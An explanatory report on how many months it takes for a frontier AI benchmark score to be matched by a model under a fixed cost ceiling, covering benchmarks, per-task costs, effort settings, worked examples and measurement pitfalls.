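# How long it takes for a frontier AI benchmark score to become available at low cost

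## The question and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence models that set records on standard tests tend to be expensive to run, and a cheaper model usually reaches the same score some months later. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scores 57 on the Intelligence Index, a composite test from the independent firm Artificial Analysis. Reaching that score costs $6.24 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. By November 17, OpenAI was selling another model, GPT-6.2 Sol, that also scores 57. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts its cost per task at about 15% of Astra's, which works out to roughly 94 cents. The same score therefore became available for less than a dollar per task within eleven weeks of Astra's release.

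How many months does it usually take for a frontier AI benchmark score to become available at low cost, and has that time grown or shrunk since 2022? In this report, "affordability lag" means the time between the first model to reach a score at any price and the first to reach it under a fixed cost ceiling.

The lag depends both on how fast the price of a given score falls and on how high that price starts. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the price of one score on a science exam fell 725-fold in under 18 months. But a fast fall doesn't guarantee a short wait. Suppose the price of any given score falls tenfold a year, and a buyer can afford ten cents a question. A score that starts at $1 a question becomes affordable after one year, and a score that starts at $100 takes three. If each new record starts out more expensive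 than the one before, the wait can get longer even though prices keep falling as fast as ever.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. The score is often the percentage that a model gets right. Because the tasks stay the same, researchers can compare models from different years and date the first time any model passed a given score, such as 75%. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and the frontier score is the highest that any model has reached by then, regardless of cost.

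Once the best models get nearly everything on a benchmark right, it can no longer be used to tell them apart, and researchers call it saturated. Because of this, no single benchmark covers the whole period since 2022, and the record has to come from several.

The usual benchmark for the earliest years is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so guessing yields about 25%. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, an article for the investment firm a16z, Appenzeller (2024) notes that when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the public in November 2021, no other model could score 42% on MMLU. GPQA Diamond is much harder. It has 198 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at the level of a doctoral student, and their writers designed them so that a web search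 would help little.

Two of the benchmarks are mathematical. AIME-style tests follow the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can grade the answers. FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems, and it too is now close to saturated. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on it, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

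SWE-bench Verified tests programming with 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model edits the project's code, and automated tests check whether the edit works. WeirdML, by the researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle, tests how well a model can do machine learning. The model writes a program that must learn from a small and unusual dataset, then gets a few chances to improve it based on its results.

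ARC-AGI began as a set of colored-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a hidden rule from a few solved examples. The third version replaced the puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions, and OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% on it for GPT-6 Astra. ARC-AGI's organizers publish the cost per task beside each score, which makes their leaderboard unusually helpful for measuring how long a score takes to become available at low cost.

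The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks rather than a single test. In the current version, knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each carry a quarter of the weight, according to Artificial Analysis's methodology. Many of the tasks are long. In one benchmark, the model works in a simulated business project with thousands of source files and must produce finished documents. In another, it changes the code of a real software project, and an attempt with any serious fault scores zero.

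Scores and costs on the Index are comparable only within the same version. On September 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 at $3.76 per task. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, which has harder tests. It lists the same, unchanged model at 50 on the new version, with a cost of $13.04 per task at the top setting. A lag measured across a version change is therefore meaningful only if someone has rerun the older models on the new version. Both scores of 57 in the opening example are from version 5, so they can be compared.

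### What it costs to run a model

Developers pay to train a model once. After that, every answer takes computing time, and the cost of producing answers with a finished model is its inference cost. Customers see it as a price per token. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one; Appenzeller reckons one to two tokens per word on average. Developers quote prices per million tokens, with one price for input (what the model reads) and a higher one for output (what it writes). The cost of a question is then simple arithmetic:

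cost per question = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

This is what the customer pays. It may be more or less than what the developer spends.

Cost is harder to calculate for long tasks. A model that works as an agent takes many steps, such as running a command and reading the result, and at each step it normally receives the whole record of its work so far as new input. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest top model, processed 28.3 billion input tokens over the whole Intelligence Index and generated 275 million output tokens, about a hundred to one, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Developers reduce the cost of repeated input by caching text that the model has already processed and charging much less when it is reused. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens for new input to Fable 5.2 and $0.20 for cached input, according to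 its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Artificial Analysis includes all of these charges in its cost per task. It divides the total cost of each benchmark by the number of tasks, then averages the results using the same weights as the Index.

### Reasoning models and effort settings

In 2021 the price per token was a fair guide to the price of an answer, because models replied more or less directly. It is no longer a fair guide for reasoning models, because developers train them to write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and the customer pays for those steps as output.

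GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens when it opened to the public. At that price, a 300-token answer cost 1.8 cents. GPT-6.2 Sol charges $10 per million output tokens, but if it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, that reasoning alone costs 10 cents. These token counts are illustrative, but they show how answering a question can cost over five times as much even though the price per token has dropped by more than 80%. The newer model can also answer questions that GPT-3 could not.

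Most reasoning models now come with an effort setting, a control that governs how much the model writes before it stops. One model can thus occupy several points on a chart of score against cost. GPT-6 Astra has five settings, and Artificial Analysis has measured them all:

| Effort setting | Intelligence Index score | Output tokens, whole Index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
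| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Raising the effort setting from low to medium adds nine points for about 8 million extra tokens, while going from xhigh to max adds two points for 22 million. Record scores depend on those last few points, which are by far the most expensive, so frontier scores cost more partly because developers and testers use the max setting. A score of 55 was available from the same model on the same day for less than half the output tokens. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, has an even wider range. On version 5, it scored 35 at $0.98 per task on low effort and 58 at $10.04 on max.

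A model's effort setting helps explain how its cost per task can rise even when its price per token falls. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per token than Fable 5.1, which was priced at $10 for input and $50 for output. But at the top effort setting, Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task, about double Fable 5.1's $13.04. This is probably because it generated 275 million output tokens, while the median for models in its price class is 72.8 million. Its score is also 15 points higher than Fable 5.1's best.

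Artificial Analysis separated the effects of price and token use for an earlier upgrade in the same family, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The price of cached input fell 75%, which saved about $1.40 per task. But Fable 5.1 produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5, and a task cost 20% more overall.

### The spread of prices in late 2026

Meta's Muse Ember, which came out on November 9, 2026, is a good example of a cheap model. At its highest effort setting it scores 36 for $0.14 per task, and Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) found no other model that did as well for less. (Meta AI Research's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) makes the same comparison, but from Artificial Analysis' data, so it isn't a second measurement.) Beside the two OpenAI models from the opening example and the current leader, it looks like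 this:

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Intelligence Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember (max) | $0.10 / $0.50 | 36 | $0.14 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | 57 | about $0.94 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | $10 / $50 | 57 | $6.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | $8 / $40 | 65 | $26.54 |

A task costs about 190 times as much with Fable 5.2 as with Muse Ember. Most of the difference comes from token prices, which are 80 times higher for new input and output and 50 times higher for cached input. The rest must come from Fable using more tokens per task. Task costs in the two middle rows don't follow token prices either. GPT-6 Astra costs more per token than Fable 5.2 but less than a quarter as much per task.

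Cost also rises very unevenly with score. Moving from Muse Ember to GPT-6.2 Sol gains 21 points and multiplies the cost by about seven. Moving from GPT-6.2 Sol to Fable 5.2 gains only eight more points but multiplies the cost by 28.

A high price doesn't guarantee a high score. Muse Wonder, a larger model from Meta, scores 44 at $6.95 per task, so GPT-6.2 Sol scores higher and costs less. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, ties with Muse Ember at 36 but costs almost three times as much. The models that matter to a buyer are those that no other model beats on both cost and score. They form the price-performance frontier, and a score becomes affordable when a model on this frontier reaches it at low cost.

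A benchmark record shows what the best model can do at any price. The model that holds the Intelligence Index record, with a score of 65, takes an average of 44 minutes and costs an average of $26.54 per task. A school or two-person company with $100 a month could run three tasks on it, or about 700 on Muse Ember. For them, the useful date is when a model that scores 65 costs 14 cents, or a dollar, per task. That date also matters to people who worry about misuse. If a frontier model acquires a dangerous ability, the lag is roughly how much warning everyone else gets before almost anyone can afford to use that ability.

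That date is still unknown for the score of 65. In Artificial Analysis's November 17 ranking, the runner-up, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.

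## How the lag is calculated

For a single benchmark, calculating the affordability lag takes six steps:

1. Choose a threshold s, such as 75%.
2. Find T(s), the first date on which any model scored at least s.
3. Choose a cost ceiling c, such as 10 cents per question.
4. Find T_c(s), the first date on which a model scored at least s at a cost of c or less.
5. Subtract: L_c(s) = T_c(s) − T(s).
6. Keep the same ceiling and repeat with other thresholds, to see whether newer and higher scores take more or less time to become cheap.

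The lag can't be negative, because low-cost models also count when identifying the first model to reach the threshold. It is zero when that first model already costs no more than the ceiling. Cost can be measured per token, per question or per task, and the examples here use cost per question.

Researchers have mostly used this method to compare other groups, especially open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures the time between a closed model crossing a threshold and an open-weight model doing the same. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, crossed some of the same ones on January 20, 2025, so each of those lags was 4.3 months. Researchers didn't consider cost in these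 studies, but they were the first to encounter most of the method's problems.

### A worked example

Here are six invented models. The ceiling is 10 cents per question, and the current date is June 2026.

| Model | Release | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 52% | $0.40 |
| B | June 2024 | 63% | $1.50 |
| C | October 2024 | 57% | $0.08 |
| D | February 2025 | 78% | $6.00 |
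| E | August 2025 | 71% | $0.09 |
| F | January 2026 | 79% | $0.60 |

If the threshold is 60%, Model B is the first to reach it, in June 2024, at $1.50 a question. Model C is cheap enough but scores only 57%. Model E scores 71% at 9 cents a question in August 2025, so the lag is 14 months.

Model D was the first to reach 75%, in February 2025, at a cost of $6. Model F reached it eleven months later for $0.60, which is still six times the $0.10 ceiling. No model has yet reached 75% within the ceiling, so this is an open lag, which has lasted 16 months so far.

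With a threshold every five points, the full result looks like this:

| Threshold | First at any cost | First under the ceiling | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A, January 2024 | C, October 2024 | 9 months |
| 55% | B, June 2024 | C, October 2024 | 4 months |
| 60% | B, June 2024 | E, August 2025 | 14 months |
| 65% | D, February 2025 | E, August 2025 | 6 months |
| 70% | D, February 2025 | E, August 2025 | 6 months |
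| 75% | D, February 2025 | none yet | at least 16 months |

The finished lags range from 4 to 14 months, with no obvious trend. A five-point change in the threshold can more than triple the calculated lag, because it changes which two models the calculation compares.

### Lags that haven't ended

The lag in the 75% row isn't final, but it is already longer than any of the finished lags. The finished lags average about 8 months if the pair of D and E counts only once, and including the 75% row would raise that average.

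Across many thresholds, leaving out the lags that have not yet ended makes the wait appear to shrink over time. Suppose half of all frontier scores always take 6 months to become affordable and the other half always take 18. Among scores first reached two years ago, all the lags have ended, and they average 12 months. Among scores first reached one year ago, only the 6-month lags have ended, so the average is 6 months. An analyst who leaves out the unfinished lags would wrongly conclude that the wait has halved.

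Lags that have not yet ended are common in real data. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compared open-weight and closed models on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. Eleven months after OpenAI's first reasoning models came out, no open-weight model had matched the advance they made. A table of finished lags would have left out this case, the most important one. An October 2025 study by Epoch AI averaged the lag only over scores that both groups had reached, which excluded the newest frontier scores.

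One remedy is to keep open lags in the data as minimums and report the median. In the invented example, the five distinct lags are 4, 6, 9, 14 and at least 16 months. The median is 9 months, however long the open lag turns out to be. The median can't be determined this way if half or more of the lags are open.

Another remedy is to date each lag by its end, as in *How far behind are open models?* Every lag that ended in January 2025 was known by the end of that month, so none are missing from that month's data, and an analyst can fairly compare lags that end now with those that ended two years ago. But if this year's records are unusually hard to match cheaply, the lags won't reflect it until cheap models have matched them.

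Dating each lag by its end can also make the earliest lags look too short. If the data start in January 2023, a measured lag that ends in June 2023 can't be longer than five months. Testing old models on new benchmarks helps by extending the data further back. WeirdML's results go back to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the earliest version still available that can handle the benchmark's long inputs. GPT-4 was first released in March 2023, so lags that start with it can be about three months too short.

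A single release can end several lags of different lengths. The data for *How far behind are open models?* include a ten-month lag for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, although a closed model had beaten its score only about six months earlier. The longer lag is there because Kimi K2.5 was also the first open-weight model to reach a lower threshold, which closed models had passed ten months before. In the invented example, Model E's score of 71% puts it six months behind the frontier, but its release also ended a 14-month lag at 60%.

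yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated only the lag at each model's own score. For a model released on date D with a score of S, the lag is D − T, where T is the first date on which any closed model scored at least S. By this measure GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because its Intelligence Index score of 51 matched GPT-5.4's. Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60 on the same version of the Index. The figure of 3.4 months gives no indication of how long those last nine points will take.

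### Thresholds, ceilings and missing models

The choice of thresholds can change the average lag even when the models stay the same. In a hypothetical example, the lags at 50%, 60% and 70% are 9, 14 and 6 months, which average almost 10 months. For the same models, the lags at 55% and 65% are 4 and 6 months, and no low-cost model has reached 75% yet, so the two completed lags average 5 months.

Spacing the thresholds more closely doesn't solve the problem. With a threshold at every percentage point from 50% to 71%, the example yields 22 finished lags, but they come from only four pairs of models. Model D passed every threshold from 64% to 71% on one day, and Model E passed them all on another, so those eight lags are one observation repeated eight times. Treating all 22 lags as independent would make the average look more than twice as precise as it is. *How far behind are open models?* counts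 each pair of models only once per benchmark.

The ceiling matters at least as much. At $1 per question instead of 10 cents, the lag at 50% drops from nine months to zero because Model A was already cheap enough, and Model F ends the open lag at 75% after 11 months. At 5 cents, every lag in the example is open. Among real models, GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 on the Intelligence Index for about 94 cents per task, so it can end a lag at a ceiling of $1 but not at 50 cents. A lag in months means little without its ceiling, and a trend that appears under only one ceiling is weak evidence.

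This calculation assumes that the benchmark has tested both the first model to reach a score and the first cheap model to match it. Omitting the first model makes T(s) too late and the lag too short, while omitting the cheap one makes the lag too long. The second error is probably more common. Epoch AI notes that its benchmark database prioritizes models near the frontier and tends to underrepresent small open-weight ones. *How far behind are open models?* excludes a threshold if an untested model would probably have changed the lag significantly. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made the initial judgments, and the people running the analysis overruled some of them, always to include more data.

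Scores vary somewhat from run to run, so the first model to cross a threshold is often one that had a good run. A larger group of models is more likely to include one that crosses early by luck. The group of all models is always larger than the group under the ceiling, so luck probably makes the lag's start date too early more often than its end date, which makes lags look slightly too long. Repeated runs reduce this error, and Epoch AI runs each model 16 times on GPQA Diamond.

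### Releases come in jumps

The frontier score stays flat for weeks or months, then jumps when a new model comes out. A cheap model's score usually falls between two of these steps, at a value no frontier model had. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes three ways to handle this: compare the cheap model with the next frontier model above it, compare it with the next one below, or fit smooth curves to both groups and measure the distance between them.

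scaling01 tried all three on Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026. The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI estimates from more than 50 benchmarks. The index works by estimating how capable each model is, how hard each benchmark is and how sharply its scores respond to capability, so that together these numbers predict the actual scores as well as possible. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 has 130 points and GPT-5 from August 2025 has 150. Kimi K3 had a preliminary score of 155.5, between two OpenAI models.

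| Method | Kimi K3's lag | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next model above (GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026) | 4.4 months | Too short, since the leader had already gone past this score |
| Next model below (GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026) | 5.3 months | Too long, since the leader hadn't quite reached this score |
| Fitted trend lines | 6.1 months | Depends on the choice of curve and hides sudden changes |

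Another method is to interpolate between the two neighboring models. scaling01 got 5.3 months this way, because Kimi K3's preliminary score was very close to GPT-5.3 Codex's. Epoch AI later put Kimi K3 at 157.3, about halfway between its neighbors, which would make the interpolated lag about 4.9 months. The new score didn't change the comparisons with the models above and below.

scaling01 prefers fitted lines, because they treat both groups alike and show whether the lag is growing. But the estimate of 6.1 months is outside the range set by Kimi K3's two neighbors. This is probably because it compares the overall Chinese and American trends, and Kimi K3 was ahead of the Chinese one. The shape of the curve is another choice. A percentage can't go above 100, so an S-shaped curve suits it better than a straight line, although Epoch AI got very similar results from both when it compared frontier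 models with those that run on one consumer graphics card.

The six-step procedure uses the first expensive model and the first cheap model to score above a threshold to set the two dates. Both models overshoot the threshold, so both dates are somewhat late, but the errors partly cancel out in the lag. This is fine for individual thresholds as long as the jumps in score are small and frequent.

Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from March 14, 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on February 29, 2024. The longest lead since then was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1, and the median for the 17 models that took the lead through June 2026 was about seven weeks. When a cheap model scores between two recent leaders, the choice of which leader to measure from therefore typically changes the lag by a few weeks. The difference would have been almost a year for a cheap model that scored between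 GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

Epoch AI gives GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released on July 18, 2024, a score of 126.9 points. The next leader above it is GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, so the lag is 3.3 months. If GPT-4o mini had scored 0.8 points lower, it would have been just below GPT-4, and the lag would have been 16 months. The 90% confidence interval for its score runs from 121.0 to 128.7, which is far too wide to determine which lag is correct.

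For this reason, Epoch AI sometimes counts a statistical tie as a match. Its October 2025 study counted DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, as matching GPT-4, with 126, after about 14 months. When Epoch AI compared open-weight models with the frontier again in 2026, the average lag was four months if ties counted and six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher.

A lead ends when any model scores higher, even by a fraction of a point and at a much higher price, so the length of a lead doesn't measure the affordability lag. Claude 3 Opus, for example, beat GPT-4 by about 0.3 points. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two possible explanations for the shorter leads, that GPT-4 was an outlier or that competition has become much fiercer. Neither implies that cheap models are catching up faster. If several companies keep overtaking one another with expensive models, leads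 get shorter, but the wait for a cheap model may get longer.

### Months behind and points behind

The score gap measures how far behind cheap models are in points instead of months. On a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, the frontier score and the best score under the ceiling form two rising curves. The lag is the horizontal distance between them, and the score gap is the vertical distance.

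The two are related through speed. If the frontier rises by v points a year and the best cheap model is g points below it, the frontier was at the cheap model's level g ÷ v years ago. In months:

lag = 12 × score gap ÷ frontier speed

The formula roughly agrees with Epoch AI's data. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points below the frontier, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has recently advanced by around 14 or 15 points a year. From these figures, the formula gives a lag of between six and seven months. The measured lag, without ties, was six months.

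This formula measures the lag looking back. Estimating how long today's best score will take to become cheap requires the cheap models' rate of improvement instead, because they still have to close the gap. If they improve more slowly than the frontier, that wait will be longer than the past lag. In scaling01's fitted trends for Chinese and American models, the lag looking back from July 2026 was about six months. But the Chinese trend doesn't reach the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, until March 2027, a lag of 11 months (with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months). Part of the difference arises because Mythos Preview was ahead of the frontier trend. Epoch AI's frontier trend line doesn't reach that score until mid-May 2026.

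The frontier's speed matters because it has changed. Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, kept the 17 that had the highest ECI score when they came out, and fitted two connected straight lines to them. The best fit has a bend on April 8, 2024. Before that date the top score rose by 8.3 points a year, and afterward by 15.5. With those speeds, the formula gives:

| | Before April 2024 | After April 2024 |
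|---|---|---|
| Frontier speed | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year |
| Lag if the score gap is 10 points | 14 months | 8 months |
| Score gap if the lag is 12 months | 8.3 points | 15.5 points |

The lag can therefore fall by almost half if cheap models improve just fast enough to stay ten points behind the frontier. If the lag instead stays at 12 months, the score gap nearly doubles. Someone waiting for a particular ability will care about the lag in months. But a steady lag could hide a growing disadvantage for someone who has to compete today against people with the best model, so they will care more about the score gap.

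The size of the acceleration is less certain than it looks in the table. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points a year before the acceleration and 13 to 18 after it, and the acceleration could have begun anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. A model with two lines did better than a single straight line in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the statistical criterion, but Epoch AI didn't compare it with a smooth exponential curve. ECI scores from before 2023 are also uncertain.

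A newer analysis by Epoch AI avoids those early scores and divides the models by type instead of by date. Reasoning models have raised the frontier by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models from March 2023 to February 2025. This supports the acceleration, but the lag depends on the size of the speedup, and the earlier study's interval for it runs from 1.3 to 3.1. At 1.3, a ten-point gap that used to mean a 14-month lag would now mean 11 months rather than 8.

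## Which cost is held under the ceiling

The date a score becomes affordable depends on which cost the ceiling limits. Researchers measure cost per token, per question attempted, per correct answer or for a whole benchmark run, and the cheaper of two models by one measure can be the more expensive by another.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) ran ten models eight times on each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, or 240 attempts per model. The table shows five of the ten models. Its last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and the rounded cost per attempt.

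| Model | Release | Output price per million tokens | Accuracy | Cost per attempt | Cost per correct answer | Cost of 240 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | $10.00 | 14.6% | $0.01 | about $0.07 | about $2 |
| o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | $4.40 | 53.3% | $0.07 | about $0.13 | about $17 |
| o1 | December 5, 2024 | $60.00 | 72.5% | $0.52 | about $0.72 | about $125 |
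| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | $7.00 | 60.8% | $0.04 | about $0.07 | about $10 |
| o3-mini | January 31, 2025 | $4.40 | 77.1% | $0.02 | about $0.03 | about $5 |

Whether GPT-4o or o3-mini is cheaper depends on which cost is measured. GPT-4o costs more than twice as much per token but only about half as much per attempt, because o3-mini is a reasoning model and generates far more tokens. Per correct answer, GPT-4o is again more expensive, at about 7 cents compared with 3 cents for o3-mini, because it fails about six times out of seven.

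The lag changes too. Of the ten models, o1-mini was the first to score 50%. Under a ceiling of $5 per million output tokens, the lag at 50% is zero, because o1-mini is already cheap enough. Under a ceiling of 5 cents per attempt, o1-mini is too expensive and the lag lasts 4.3 months, until DeepSeek-R1. At 5 cents per correct answer it lasts 4.6 months, until o3-mini. (All three figures treat the prices in the table as launch prices, which some of them aren't.)

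### Price per token

Developers charge different prices for input and output, so a ceiling on the price per token needs a weighted average:

price per token = w × input price + (1 − w) × output price

Here w is the share of tokens that are input. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses three input tokens for every output token, so w is 0.75. With that weighting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, averages $6 per million and is cheaper than DeepSeek-R1, at $7 for both. With equal weights, Sonnet averages $9 and is more expensive.

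No single weighting suits every task. When coding agents ran on Kimi K3 at low effort in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while output made up less than 4% of the tokens and more than half of the cost. The amount of text in a token also varies, because each developer splits text differently. *Switchcraft* (2026) compared two small models with the same input price, Qwen-3.5-9B and GPT-5-nano. Qwen's output price is lower, but a query to it cost 29% more because it split the same input into about twice as many tokens and also wrote more.

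Models with lower listed prices often cost more to use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task and found this in 21.8% of comparisons, with costs up to 28 times higher. A later version of the study, with 336 comparisons, puts the share at about a third, according to *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026). Most of the variation in cost comes from reasoning text that the customer never sees. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning took up a median of 94.7% of the spending on generated tokens in runs with reasoning switched on.

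### Cost per question attempted

The cost per attempt is the cost per question defined earlier, with cached input billed at its lower price and reasoning billed as output. The customer pays it whether or not the answer is right. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of research-level physics problems, calculates cost this way and averages it over five runs per problem.

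When costs vary widely between problems, whether a model meets the ceiling can depend on whether the average or the median is used. Moon gave Claude Fable 5 the 30 problems of AIME 2026, and it solved all of them at an average of 21.6 cents each. The median was 10.5 cents, and the most expensive problem cost $1.99. Fable 5 would therefore meet a ceiling of 15 cents if it applied to the median, but not if it applied to the average. The average is the better choice for a buyer with many questions because it determines the total bill, but an average over 30 problems is imprecise. Moon's 95% interval for it runs from 11 to 37 cents.

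A ceiling also has to suit the task. Coding agents use about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single reasoning question, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), so a 10-cent limit that is more than enough for a contest problem would exclude most agents. Agents' costs are also harder to establish. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a data-analysis task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra, about 150 times the 5.5 cents it cost with a GLM model. GLM's usage records don't show which input came from the cache, so its true cost may have been even lower.

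### Cost per correct answer

Erol and colleagues call the expected cost of one correct answer the cost-of-pass. For a model m and a problem p it is

v(m, p) = C(m, p) ÷ R(m, p)

where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that the attempt succeeds. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average, so at 2 cents per attempt its cost-of-pass is 8 cents. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and a buyer who stops at the first correct answer must be able to recognize it. Independence can fail badly. At its default effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5 gave Moon the same wrong answer to one AIME problem five times out of five.

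If a model never solves a problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite. To keep the average finite, Erol and colleagues add a human expert as another option, at $20 per AIME problem, and use whichever option is cheapest for each problem. The average over all problems is the frontier cost-of-pass, which they tracked as new models came out between May 2024 and early 2025. They fitted the curve

frontier cost-of-pass = a × e^(−bt) + c

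in which c is a floor that the cost approaches but never reaches. The part above the floor halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024. Over a full year, those rates amount to declines of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold. The models came out over less than nine months, though, so the yearly figures go beyond the data.

Most of the decline on AIME came from models solving problems that had previously needed a human. With GPT-4o and the human expert as the only options, the average cost was $14.01 per problem. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini lowered it to $2.03. These figures match the human solving 21 of the 30 problems in the first case and 3 in the second, since the human's pay alone would then average $14.00 and $2.00 per problem. The models' fees add only a few cents. When Erol and colleagues based the human's cost on tutors' pay in India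 instead, the o3-mini figure fell to 49 cents with the same model. A 3.23-fold decline in this measure therefore doesn't mean that the price of AI fell 3.23-fold.

Cheap guessing can also produce a low cost-of-pass. Erol and colleagues had a small model answer GPQA Diamond's multiple-choice questions at random. Its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, while the best genuine result, with the human expert as a fallback, was $8.07.

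Guessing isn't a problem for the affordability lag, because a model that guesses never reaches a high threshold. The threshold also largely adjusts for accuracy, because a model that scores at least s has a cost per correct answer no higher than its cost per attempt divided by s. At a threshold of 75%, the cost per correct answer is at most a third higher than the cost per attempt, but at 10% it can be ten times as high. On AIME 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra got 28 of 30 problems right at 2.3 cents per attempt and 2.5 cents per correct answer.

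Without an accuracy threshold, cost per correct answer can favor a weaker result. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen-4B, with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1% and its average token use from 1,943 to 8,728. Per correct answer, that is about 11,300 tokens with reasoning and 3,700 without, but someone who needs 75% accuracy can't use the setting without reasoning. Cost per question attempted is therefore the most suitable measure for the lag, and cost per task is the equivalent for agents.

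### Cost of the whole run

The cost of a benchmark run is the sum of all its attempts:

run cost = number of questions × attempts per question × average cost per attempt

*Artificial Effort* (2026) defines total cost as the sum of the input and output charges for every run of a task. This total is easy to check against a bill, but it depends on how many times the tester runs each question. Running each question 16 times costs 16 times as much as running it once, so totals are comparable only for the same questions and the same number of attempts.

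On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high effort to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low effort to do the same. Epoch AI estimates that this made the run about three times cheaper. Because token use fell almost ninefold, each GPT-5.2 output token must have cost nearly three times as much as one from o4-mini.

### Why an average price can stand still

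Some economists measure the price of AI with an index that covers the whole market, as statistical agencies do for computers. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, built several such indices for January 2025 to July 2026, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models.

The simplest price index is a matched-model index, which compares each model's price with its own price a month earlier. It fell by 0.07 a year in natural logarithms, which means dividing the price by e^0.07 (about 1.07) each year, a decline of about 7%.

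Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, or an equally good one for less, and a matched-model index records neither. Suppose a model that scores 60% costs $10, and a year later another developer releases one that also scores 60% but costs $1. If the first model still costs $10, the index doesn't change, even though the lowest price of a 60% score has fallen by 90%.

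Zhu's main index adjusts for quality. It uses a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores and fits this equation to the prices:

log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect + error

The coefficient β measures how much more customers pay for a more capable model, and the month effects measure how prices change when capability stays the same. The index formed by the month effects fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), which is a 1.67-fold decline, or about 40% a year. The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 7% a year, so the whole decline came from better models. Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and OpenAI's small GPT-5 models entered the data. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

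An earlier version of the study gave yearly falls of 0.73 (2.1-fold) with the quality adjustment and 0.10 (1.1-fold) without it. Those figures included August 2026, the only month for which Zhu took prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. The median change was zero for the 203 models with prices in both July and August, so Zhu attributed the apparent drop to the change of source and removed August.

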